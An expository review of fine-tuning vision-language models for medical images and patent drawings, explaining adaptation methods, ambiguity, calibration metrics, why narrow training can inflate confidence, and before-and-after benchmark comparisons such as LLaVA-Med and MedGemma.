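# Fine-tuning vision-language models for medical images and legal diagrams: control, overconfidence and assurance

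## What fine-tuning changes, and what control, ambiguity and overconfidence mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together and produces either text or a score for how well the images and text match. Developers first train it on a large, varied collection of pictures and captions. Many then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower collection, such as chest X-rays or patent drawings. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

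General models often do poorly on specialist images. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared a general visual assistant to a layperson, who either declines to answer a biomedical question or gets it wrong. The paper's own biomedical assistant, developed at Microsoft, was an early attempt to do better through fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune usually hope for clearer answers and steadier behaviour as well as better accuracy. It matters whether they get them, and whether training makes the model overconfident, because a wrong answer in medicine or law can lead to a missed diagnosis or the loss of a property right.

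A legal diagram is a drawing whose content has legal effect or serves as evidence, such as a patent drawing, a site plan or a sketch of a road accident. A floor plan from an estate agent's brochure becomes a legal diagram when it is attached to a lease to show which rooms the tenant takes. Most published work on VLMs for legal diagrams concerns patent drawings, so it gives little direct evidence about site plans or accident sketches.

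Medical research is also done on a far larger scale. Li and colleagues drew on a collection of 15 million biomedical image-text pairs, while *PatentLMM* (2025), which introduced a model for describing patent figures, came with about 355,000 figures and their descriptions. Patent drawings look different from the photographs that most VLMs are first trained on. Awale, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2025) note in *Patent Figure Classification using Large Vision-language Models* that the drawings are mostly black-and-white or grey, sparse and abstract. They also use special views, such as exploded and cross-sectional projections, and thin lines that connect reference numbers to parts.

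### Two families of model

One family of vision-language models scores how well an image fits a text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the two embeddings in each real pair and lowers it in the other N² − N.

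A CLIP-type model becomes a classifier when somebody writes a phrase for each category, such as "a chest X-ray with pneumonia" and "a normal chest X-ray". The model computes the similarity c between the image and each phrase and turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s · c(k)) / Σ exp(s · c(j))

The sum runs over all the phrases, and s is a scale learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. With s at 100, similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The probabilities always add up to one over the listed phrases, so one phrase can get a high probability even when none of them fits the image. CLIP also has medical versions. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) compared four general CLIP models with four that had medical training.

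Models in the other family write text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, described a simple version with three parts. An image encoder (LLaVA used CLIP's) turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector, in this case a single matrix, converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted image alongside the question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two families by whether they have a separate text encoder, which newer models often drop, leaving the text to a language model. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent models have gradually converged on this design.

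Google's MedGemma 1.5 is a current medical example. Going by the token counts in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model uses 256 token positions for each 896-by-896-pixel image and takes a CT scan as a stack of up to 85 such images.

Dividing the models into two families is a simplification. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists four overlapping types, adding models that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image or text and models that generate pictures as well as words. Two families are enough for discussing confidence, because a match score and a written answer express it in different ways.

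### Which weights each method changes

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Adaptation methods differ in which weights they change and in what they reward, and the common names for these methods mix the two distinctions.

Continued pretraining repeats the original kind of training with specialist material added. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google's developers retrained the first MedGemma's image encoder on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches from microscope slides. They gave medical data a weight of only 2% in the training mixture so that the encoder would keep its general abilities. They then trained the language model to work with the altered encoder, using a mixture with 10% medical images. For MedGemma 1.5, the developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the language model further. People use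 the terms for these stages loosely, and the newer report calls this one both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning in the stricter sense gives the model an image, a question and a target answer, and raises the probability of each successive token in the target. The objective does not reward other, equally defensible answers, which is one way narrow training might inflate confidence. Training can update any part of the model. Li and colleagues first trained only the connector on 600,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the connector and the language model together on question-and-answer conversations. They kept the image encoder fixed throughout. Awale and colleagues, working with patent figures, trained only their model's connector, which has 188 million weights.

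Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a B and an A of rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. After training, a developer can merge BA into W₀, and can later subtract it to recover the base model. Any output can change while BA is in place, even though the original weights are recoverable. *PatentVision* (2025), a system that drafts patent specifications from claims and drawings, used LoRA to adapt three general VLMs because full fine-tuning needed too much hardware.

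Prompt tuning leaves every weight of the model unchanged and learns a few input vectors. The standard method for CLIP-type models is CoOp, from *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). CoOp replaces the words a person would write before the category name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors trained to improve classification. Sharifdeen and colleagues trained such prompts with 16 examples per category. Users can read and edit a written prompt, but a learned one generally remains a vector whose change in meaning nobody can observe directly, as *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) notes.

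Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to a question, a rule scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The method suits questions whose answers can be checked, such as multiple-choice questions, and developers do not have to write example reasoning for the model to copy. *Med-R1* (2025) and *MedVLM-R1* (2025) both applied it to medical visual question answering (VQA), a test in which a model answers questions about an image. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes Med-R1's rewards as rules derived from medical guidelines.

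GRPO determines what training rewards but not which weights change, so a developer can use it to train a whole model or only LoRA matrices. The choice of reward matters a good deal. For microscope slides, MedGemma 1.5's developers used reinforcement learning with a reward based on word overlap with the reference text. Such a reward favours the reference's phrasing as well as its content.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

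Ambiguity means that an image or a question has several defensible readings, or that one answer can be worded in several ways. Two examples are a chest X-ray with a faint haze at the base of one lung and a patent drawing of a modular tool storage drawer, which Awale and colleagues use.

The image itself may be unclear. The haze could be a little fluid, some collapsed lung or an early infection, and two careful radiologists may disagree about it. In the drawing, the leading line from a reference number might stop where the drawer front meets its rail, so the number could name either part. Captions often give little help. *Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain* (2024) notes that many say only that a figure shows another embodiment of the invention, which satisfies the formal rules and leaves the substance to the detailed description. Even expert labels can be inconsistent. Awale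 and colleagues call the drawer's projection cross-sectional in their caption and exploded in their main text. That may be a slip, but training on either label would treat it as correct.

The question may be ambiguous even when the image is sharp. "Is the left side affected?" can mean the patient's left or the left of the picture, and on a standard frontal chest X-ray the patient's left appears on the right of the picture. "What kind of figure is this?" could refer to the type of drawing, the projection, the object or the patent class. Awale and colleagues treat those as four separate tasks.

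The same answer can also be worded in several ways. "Pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung" describe one finding, and "tool drawer" and "drawer for storing tools" describe one object. One source of Awale and colleagues' data held 22,394 distinct descriptions of projections, which they mapped to seven categories. A test that requires an exact string match will mark many correct answers wrong, so for open questions they matched answers to categories by similarity of meaning. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, also grouped equivalent answers before measuring confidence.

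Fine-tuning can largely remove variation in wording by teaching the model a standard vocabulary. It can resolve an unclear question only by teaching the model a convention, such as always reading "left" as the patient's left. This makes the model predictable, but it will still be wrong when a user means the other side. Unclear images are harder to resolve, although specialist training can help with a shadow that would puzzle a layperson but not a radiologist. When an image fits two diagnoses equally well, more training on similar images cannot determine which is correct. That requires more information, such as another scan or the patient's history, or the patent's description in the case of a patent drawing.

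Training can make the doubt less visible. Li and colleagues had GPT-4, a text model that never saw the pictures, turn captions into training conversations. One caption described a lung lesion with "likely extension into the chest wall". The resulting conversation includes a question about whether the lesion extends into the chest wall, and the answer starts with "Yes" before repeating that the extension is likely. Test labels can also lose doubt. MedGemma's developers counted "uncertain" labels as negative on one version of a chest X-ray test set and left those cases out of another. A model could not earn credit for answering "uncertain" under either rule.

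### Four parts of control

Control is how far a user can set in advance what the system answers about, what form its answers take, and when it declines to answer. Training can improve one of the four parts of control while damaging another.

Scope is the range of possible answers. Older medical VQA systems picked from a fixed list, as Li and colleagues explain, while generative models can write anything. A fixed list rules out irrelevant answers, but also any correct answer that is not on it.

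Format is the form a reply takes. Awale and colleagues gave the same model yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions, ending each with a short instruction such as "Choose one option." Fine-tuning on thousands of replies in one format is a direct way to get that format, but a correctly formatted reply can still be false. Style can change too. To generate chest X-ray reports, MedGemma's developers chose the version of the model from before the final training stages, because it followed the style of the reference reports more closely and the scoring was sensitive to style.

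A consistent system gives the same answer to the same case when only incidental details change. Developers can remove random variation by always taking the most probable token, as Google's developers did when testing MedGemma 1.5, but answers can still vary with the user's phrasing. Google's developers tuned their prompts by hand and acknowledged that changing them sometimes affected scores significantly.

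A model's willingness to decline is the easiest part to lose without anyone noticing. A base model that declines to read an X-ray is unhelpful, and fine-tuning aims to change that. But if every training question comes with an answer, the model never sees an example of a case it should decline. A CLIP-type classifier can't decline unless somebody adds a way to do so, such as a rule that sends a case to a person when the highest probability falls below a threshold. Sending cases to a person because confidence is low is called deferral, and it works only as well as the confidence score it uses.

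### Confidence and calibration

For models that write text, a confidence score can come from three places. The first is token probabilities, which the model computes for the words of its answer. They are easy to obtain, but Byun and colleagues regard them as largely limited to questions with fixed answers. The second is agreement between repeated answers, which works for open questions. Byun and colleagues asked each question 20 times, so if 17 of the 20 answers mean "effusion", the confidence is 85%. This multiplies the computation needed, and somebody must decide which wordings count as the same. The third is a figure the model generates when the user asks how confident it is. This works even with commercial systems whose internal probabilities are hidden, but it has no theoretical guarantee, and the figure may reflect instruction-following more than real uncertainty.

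A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence means average confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. Sharifdeen and colleagues also use "overconfidence" for single wrong answers that carry high confidence. Even a well-calibrated model can be overconfident in this second sense, because some of the answers it gives at 95% confidence will be wrong.

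The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model gives 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 84 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.6 |
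| 65% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 0 | 0.4 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15. Average confidence is 83% and overall accuracy is 68%, so overall overconfidence is also 15 points. The two figures match only because no group is underconfident. If 64 of the 80 less confident answers had been right, that group would be underconfident by 15 points. The ECE would then rise to 0.21, and overall overconfidence would fall to 9 points.

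ECE is less reliable for very overconfident models because nearly all their answers fall into the groups near 100% confidence, leaving too few in the other groups to measure. Byun and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a variant, adaptive calibration error (ACE), which puts the same number of answers in each group.

Neither figure measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC of confidence (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, 136 right answers and 64 wrong ones make 8,704 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,352 pairs and the two tie in 4,480, so the AUROC is (2,352 + 2,240) / 8,704, or about 0.53.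 A hospital that sent only the 65% answers to a radiologist would catch 28 of the 64 errors and miss the other 36.

Post-hoc calibration adjusts confidence scores after training without changing the answers. Relabelling the 95% group as 70% would bring the ECE on these 200 answers to zero. The AUROC would stay at 0.53 because the order of the answers by confidence would not change, and the more confident group would still contain the same 36 errors.

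## Theory: why narrow training can sharpen answers and inflate confidence

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy loss. For a single example this is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target answer. The loss is 0.693 when p is 50%, 0.105 when p is 90%, and zero only when p is 100%. Minimising it on a narrow dataset makes answers more uniform and can raise the model's confidence above its accuracy. The two effects are easy to confuse because some confidence scores rise in both cases.

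### Settled wording and unclear images

Suppose a base model given the hazy chest X-ray described earlier assigns 30% probability to "pleural effusion", 20% to "fluid around the lung" and 50% to "collapsed lung". Fine-tuning on reports that always write "pleural effusion" can move the 20% to that phrase, raising its probability to 50%, although the total probability of fluid was already 50%.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle this by grouping answers by meaning and adding up the probabilities within each group. Measured that way, confidence in fluid is 50% both before and after training. A score based on the exact phrase rises by 20 points, which could be mistaken for growing overconfidence.

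Suppose a training set holds 100 images with the same haze, 60 labelled "effusion" and 40 labelled "collapse". Average loss is lowest (0.673) when the model gives effusion a probability of 60%, and it rises to 1.229 at 95%. Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), an influential early study of overconfidence in deep networks. A model can therefore learn to express a recurring ambiguity if it has enough examples. But a small collection may hold only one such image, with one label. The data then contain no evidence that the other reading was defensible, and the loss on that image keeps falling until the model gives the label 100%, even though the image is as unclear as before.

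### Why loss keeps falling after the answer is right

Take a question with two possible answers. The model gives each a raw score, and the margin m is the score of its preferred answer minus the score of the other. Its confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If the preferred answer is right, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). If it is wrong, the loss is m + ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin | Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss if 70% are right |
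|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4.018 | 1.22 |

In a CLIP-type model with a scale of 100, similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 give a margin of 2. Widening the gap by 0.02 doubles the margin to 4.

Once the model answers every training example correctly, further training can still cut its training loss by about 86% by raising all the margins from 2 to 4, without changing any answer. But if 70% of its answers to new cases are right, average loss on those cases rises from 0.73 to 1.22, because each wrong answer adds almost twice as much loss as before. The model is then 98% confident in its answers to new cases, although only 70% of them are right. For this to happen, the model must fit nearly all its training examples, its developers must keep training it, and the larger margins must carry over to new cases.

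Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who judged progress by accuracy would have kept training. They also linked miscalibration to larger networks and weaker regularisation (penalties that restrain the weights), but said they could not claim causality.

Those classifiers began with random weights, whereas fine-tuning begins with a model that can already do part of the task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined that case in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, using Llama3-8B, a text-only model. They sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them. When they trained it on familiar questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. When they trained it on unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence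 rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 after training on familiar questions. If the result carries over to images, training on routine scans that the base model already reads correctly would harm calibration most.

### Why a model may stop declining

Training data for visual question answering rarely include "cannot tell" as a target. Suppose a base model declines each question with probability 20%. If fine-tuning removes that response and shares its probability proportionally among the other answers, the probability of every target rises by a factor of 1.25. Loss then falls by ln 1.25, or 0.223, on every example, even though the model has learned nothing about the images. As long as no target contains a refusal, training loss is lowest when the model never refuses.

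Grading can have the same effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none, so declining to answer is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong grading.

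They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering, so it would do better to decline. Answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied a related idea in training by rewarding "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The tests used text, so they don't show whether a VLM would learn to decline because an image is unclear or because a question is phrased in a certain way.

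### Rewards that ignore confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers favours giving the most likely answer every time, even when the case is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the haze is labelled "effusion" in 60% of cases and "collapse" in the other 40%. At one point per correct answer, a model that always answers "effusion" earns an average of 0.60 points per case. A model that answers "effusion" 60% of the time and "collapse" 40% of the time earns only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Cross-entropy would instead favour giving "effusion" a 60% probability. If confidence were measured by asking the rewarded model the same question 20 times, all 20 answers would match, although the model is right in only 60% of cases.

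Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Without a term that encourages variety, the best solution gives incorrect responses no probability. They also state that it puts all its probability on a single correct response, which is slightly too strong because a model that split its probability between two correct wordings would earn the same reward. When they trained the text model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of calibration error that counts only overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

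Confidence that a model states in words has a further problem. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model earns the same for a right answer at "50% sure" and at "99% sure". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. When the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

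p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p and rises with p, so the model scores higher both by being more accurate and by stating its actual chance of being right. At p = 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.49 and stating 100% scores 0.40.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the base model had an ECE of 0.53 because it was right only 39.7% of the time. Correctness-only training reduced ECE to 0.37 by raising accuracy to 63.0%. Training with the added penalty brought ECE down to 0.03, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1%). On six other sets of questions, correctness-only training hardly changed accuracy and raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

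Researchers disagree about whether the penalty reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues prove that it does not change which answer is best. Ma and colleagues found that the same method was noticeably less accurate than ordinary GRPO on a competition mathematics test. They argue that right answers tend to carry high confidence, so a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, which works against calibration in an overconfident model. The two results are compatible because the proof describes the best possible end point, while the conflict arises during training. Ma and colleagues avoided the conflict by training the answer and the confidence statement with separate rewards.

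Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Confidence* that when medical VLMs are trained with GRPO, the correctness reward also gives no supervision for confidence. They warn that rewarding stated confidence directly can drive it towards 0 or 1.

### When the disease is rarer than in training

A model can be perfectly calibrated on its training mix and still be overconfident in a clinic. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients who have a disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who do not). Here is what happens with 1,000 patients:

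| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | about 16% | 99.8% |

If a model learned from equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and attaches 90% confidence to every result, that figure is correct for the training mix. At 2% prevalence, about five out of six positive results are false alarms. The usual summary statistics can miss this. The model is right for about 900 of every 1,000 patients, its average confidence is 90%, and all its answers fall into one confidence group, so its ECE is zero. The error appears only when positive and negative results are checked separately.

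Prompt tuning often starts from such a balanced set, because developers commonly give the model the same number of images per category. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a constant shift in the margin corrects for the change in prevalence. The odds of disease fall from 1 to 1 in training to 1 to 49 in the clinic, so the margin in favour of disease should fall by ln 49, or about 3.9. Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the margin after training, can learn this correction from local cases. The same arithmetic applies to a patent-drawing classifier trained on equal numbers of common and rare drawing types.

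### Why overconfidence may not follow

Cross-entropy can also produce good calibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, it can lower its expected loss by reducing that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They conjecture that ordinary training finds such adjustments whenever a model can easily predict the spread of its own answers. In more than 650 evaluations of text models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Reasoning at length before answering often made calibration worse on mathematics problems, and it made base models underconfident.

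The argument extends to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral-7B and found that the supervised version was better calibrated than one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The literature summary in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), however, attributes overconfidence to supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Part of the disagreement may come from the data. The proof concerns expected loss on the kind of cases being tested, while developers minimise loss on the examples they have. The two losses stay close when a model is trained once on a large, varied collection, but can diverge when it is trained many times on a few dozen X-rays.

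Relevant pretraining can help, since a model with useful medical features gets more new cases right and needs less further training. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, contrary to the trend Guo and colleagues had reported, but the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that more pretraining can also harm calibration, because it makes more of the fine-tuning examples familiar. Deleting those examples is unreliable, because removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one test and worsened it on another.

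Early stopping interrupts the growth of the margins. In the two-answer example, training should ideally stop at a margin of 0.85, where confidence equals the 70% accuracy. Developers would have to watch loss on held-out cases to find that point. Stopping there might sacrifice some accuracy, as the fall in error from 29% to 27% in Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests. The best stopping point may also depend on the confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that how well some scores ranked a text model's answers changed considerably from one pass through the data to the next.

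Label smoothing lowers the training target for the labelled answer from 100% to, for example, 95%, with 5% for the other answer. Loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.94 and rises beyond it, so training no longer pushes confidence up without limit. But the same 95% target applies to clear and unclear images, and it is still too high for a model that is right 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied smoothing and similar penalties only to examples that the model had already mastered. For Llama3-8B, this cut ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

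Training few weights limits how closely a model can fit its examples, which should weaken the mechanism. Prompt tuning is the extreme case. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tested prompt-tuned CLIP models on 11 general image collections. The models were underconfident on the categories in their training data and overconfident on new ones. The underconfidence is the opposite of what the two-answer derivation predicts for a model that fits its training data closely. The paper attributes both errors to margins, which were too small on the trained categories and too large on the new ones.

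Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* that medical prompt tuning raised calibration error as well as accuracy, and that about 22% of the wrong answers in their analysis had confidence of 90% or more. A few learned vectors can do this because they change every category's text embedding, and the scale then magnifies small changes in similarity. Basu and colleagues link the overconfidence to category embeddings that had moved closer together. This is a correlation, and the geometry alone does not explain it, because moving two category embeddings closer together reduces the largest margin any image can produce between them.

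## Before-and-after comparisons on medical images

Researchers can find out what medical training adds by giving a medical model and its base model the same questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven text-only models and two VLMs and found little benefit. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of text-only models to ten and also fine-tuned each model on the tests' own training questions. Newer medical models have beaten their base models on images by much wider margins, although most of those figures come from the models' developers.

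### LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo

Jeong and colleagues compared two pairs of VLMs: LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with Open-Flamingo. The models in each pair have the same size and design and differ only in their medical training, most of which used images and text from published biomedical articles. Jeong and colleagues used eight tests, all with fixed answer options. Three used radiology or pathology images: VQA-RAD (272 questions), SLAKE (415) and PathVQA (3,391). The other five were medical subjects from MMMU, a collection of exam questions with pictures, with 25 questions each.

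A model's score can change with trivial features of the prompt, such as whether the word "Question" follows hash signs or sits between asterisks, and the format that suits one model rarely suits another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose each model's prompt separately. They combined 11 formats with ten sets of worked examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on separate validation questions. To check whether chance could explain a difference in accuracy between two models, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recorded the difference each time. They counted a model as better only if the middle 95% of those differences all favored it.

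With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical VLMs won one of 16 comparisons, tied 12 and lost three. With three worked examples, they won one, tied 13 and lost two. When both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the three larger tests, the medical VLMs won one comparison (Med-Flamingo, by 3.5 points on PathVQA), tied four and lost one.

The text-only models did somewhat better. Without worked examples, they won 9% of comparisons on medical knowledge and lost about 35%. After fine-tuning, they won 54% and lost none, although the average gain was just 1.6 points. On questions about clinical notes, 91% of the comparisons for the fine-tuned models were ties.

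A tie does not show that two models are equally good. Ten of the 16 VLM comparisons used only 25 questions. Suppose that on 40% of questions one model is right and the other wrong. With 25 questions, chance could then produce a gap of about 25 percentage points in either direction, so only a larger improvement would count as a win. The same calculation gives 6 to 8 points for SLAKE and VQA-RAD and about 2 points for PathVQA. The evidence against a benefit therefore comes mainly from these three tests, where the two models in each pair had similar accuracy.

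Earlier papers had reported gains partly because of how they compared the models. The LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo papers tested against the base models, but they did not choose prompts separately for each model or check whether chance could explain the differences. When Jeong and colleagues chose prompts only for the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the medical VLMs' wins without worked examples rose from one in 16 to ten in 16.

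### MedGemma and Gemma

Google built MedGemma 4B from Gemma 3 4B, a general model with the same design and about 4 billion weights. MedGemma's training data included 231,483 chest X-rays with hospital reports, 199,258 photographs of the retina, and the microscope patches mentioned earlier. The *MedGemma Technical Report* compares the two models on several kinds of image.

The chest X-ray scores below are F1 scores averaged over several conditions. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged cases that are right and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. The other tests are multiple-choice and are scored by accuracy. "New" means that Google's developers did not use data from that source at any stage of development.

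| Test | Cases | Source | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, labels checked by radiologists | 1,532 | Used in training | 81.2 | 88.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, original labels | 2,461 | Used in training | 26.7 | 40.5 |
| CheXpert X-rays | 668 | New | 32.6 | 48.1 |
| ChestX-ray14 X-rays | 1,962 | New | 32.0 | 50.1 |
| Microscope patches | 450 | Similar to training | 37.1 | 69.8 |
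| Skin photographs | 1,996 | Similar to training | 52.5 | 71.8 |
| Retina photographs | 3,161 | Used in training | 14.4 | 64.9 |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions with images | 2,000 | New | 22.3 | 24.4 |

MedGemma's X-ray gains were larger on the two new collections (15.5 and 18.1 points) than on MIMIC-CXR (7.7 and 13.8 points), so they did not depend on training on images from the same hospital. The model still scored only about 50 on the new collections, and its gain of 2.1 points on MedXpertQA could be due to chance. On this evidence, the training taught the model to recognise common findings across hospitals but did little to improve its answers to difficult questions that combine images with wider medical knowledge.

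MedGemma's largest gain over Gemma, 50 points on the retina test, may come partly from learning which grades of disease are common in the EyePACS screening programme, rather than from reading retinas better. The test photographs came from EyePACS, and MedGemma had trained on others from the same programme. Gemma scored only 14.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the test's five options.

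Google's comparison was also less strict than that of Jeong and colleagues. The developers tuned MedGemma's prompts by hand. They gave the general models a helpful role, such as radiology assistant, but did not report searching separately for each model's best prompt. They also ran each question only once. Gemma 3's 27-billion-weight version scored lower than its 4-billion version on all four X-ray tests, which might mean that the prompts suited some general models badly. Chance is less likely to explain the big gaps. On the 450 microscope patches, it could account for at most about 9 of the 33 points separating the models.

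The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* includes tests on harder image types. On CT scans, each question asked whether a condition was present, and half the cases for each condition had it, so guessing would score 50%. The base model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 54.5% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 61.1%. On MRI scans, the scores were 51.1% and 64.7%. MedGemma 1.5 was still wrong on more than a third of the questions, and both tests used data from the same sources as its training. On a public set of paired X-rays, where the model had to decide whether a condition had improved, stayed the same or worsened, MedGemma 1.5 scored 65.7% and Gemma scored 59.0%.

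Medical training modestly lowered scores on broader tests. MedGemma 4B scored 39.1% on MMLU Pro, a general-knowledge test, compared with Gemma's 43.6%, and 47.3% on the full MMMU exam collection, compared with Gemma's 48.8%.

### Training for one task

Developers can also train MedGemma further for a single task, though the gains vary widely. Google's developers updated all of its weights in one pass through each training set. On microscope patches from a bowel-cancer collection that MedGemma had not been trained on before, F1 rose from 32.8 to 94.5. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, F1 rose from 59.7 to 71.5, but accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%. Accuracy changes little when a model gets better at detecting a condition that most images do not show. In both cases, the test images came from the same collection as the new training images, so the results do not show how well the trained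 models would work at another hospital.

*Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs* (2025), an independent example, trained MedGemma on captions written by a larger "teacher" model. An automatic score for faithfulness rose from 0.30 to 0.57 on retina photographs, which the developers took as evidence of fewer invented details. But the model had learned to reproduce the teacher's captions, so the score is weak evidence about details the teacher got wrong.

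*Adapting Foundation Vision-Language Models to Medical Diagnosis via Query-Driven Expert Bridging* (Li, Ghahremani and Wachinger, 2025) compared CLIP, a model that matches images with text, before and after several kinds of training on five chest X-ray collections. The comparison used AUC, which works like the AUROC of confidence but measures how well a model's scores separate images with a disease from those without it. An AUC of 50% is again equal to guessing.

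| Collection | CLIP before training | All weights fine-tuned | Prompt tuning (CoOp) | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | 51.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 51.7 | 58.1 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 50.1 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 59.9 |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 39.0 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| COVIDx CXR-4 | 50.7 | 59.6 | 56.9 | 62.2 |

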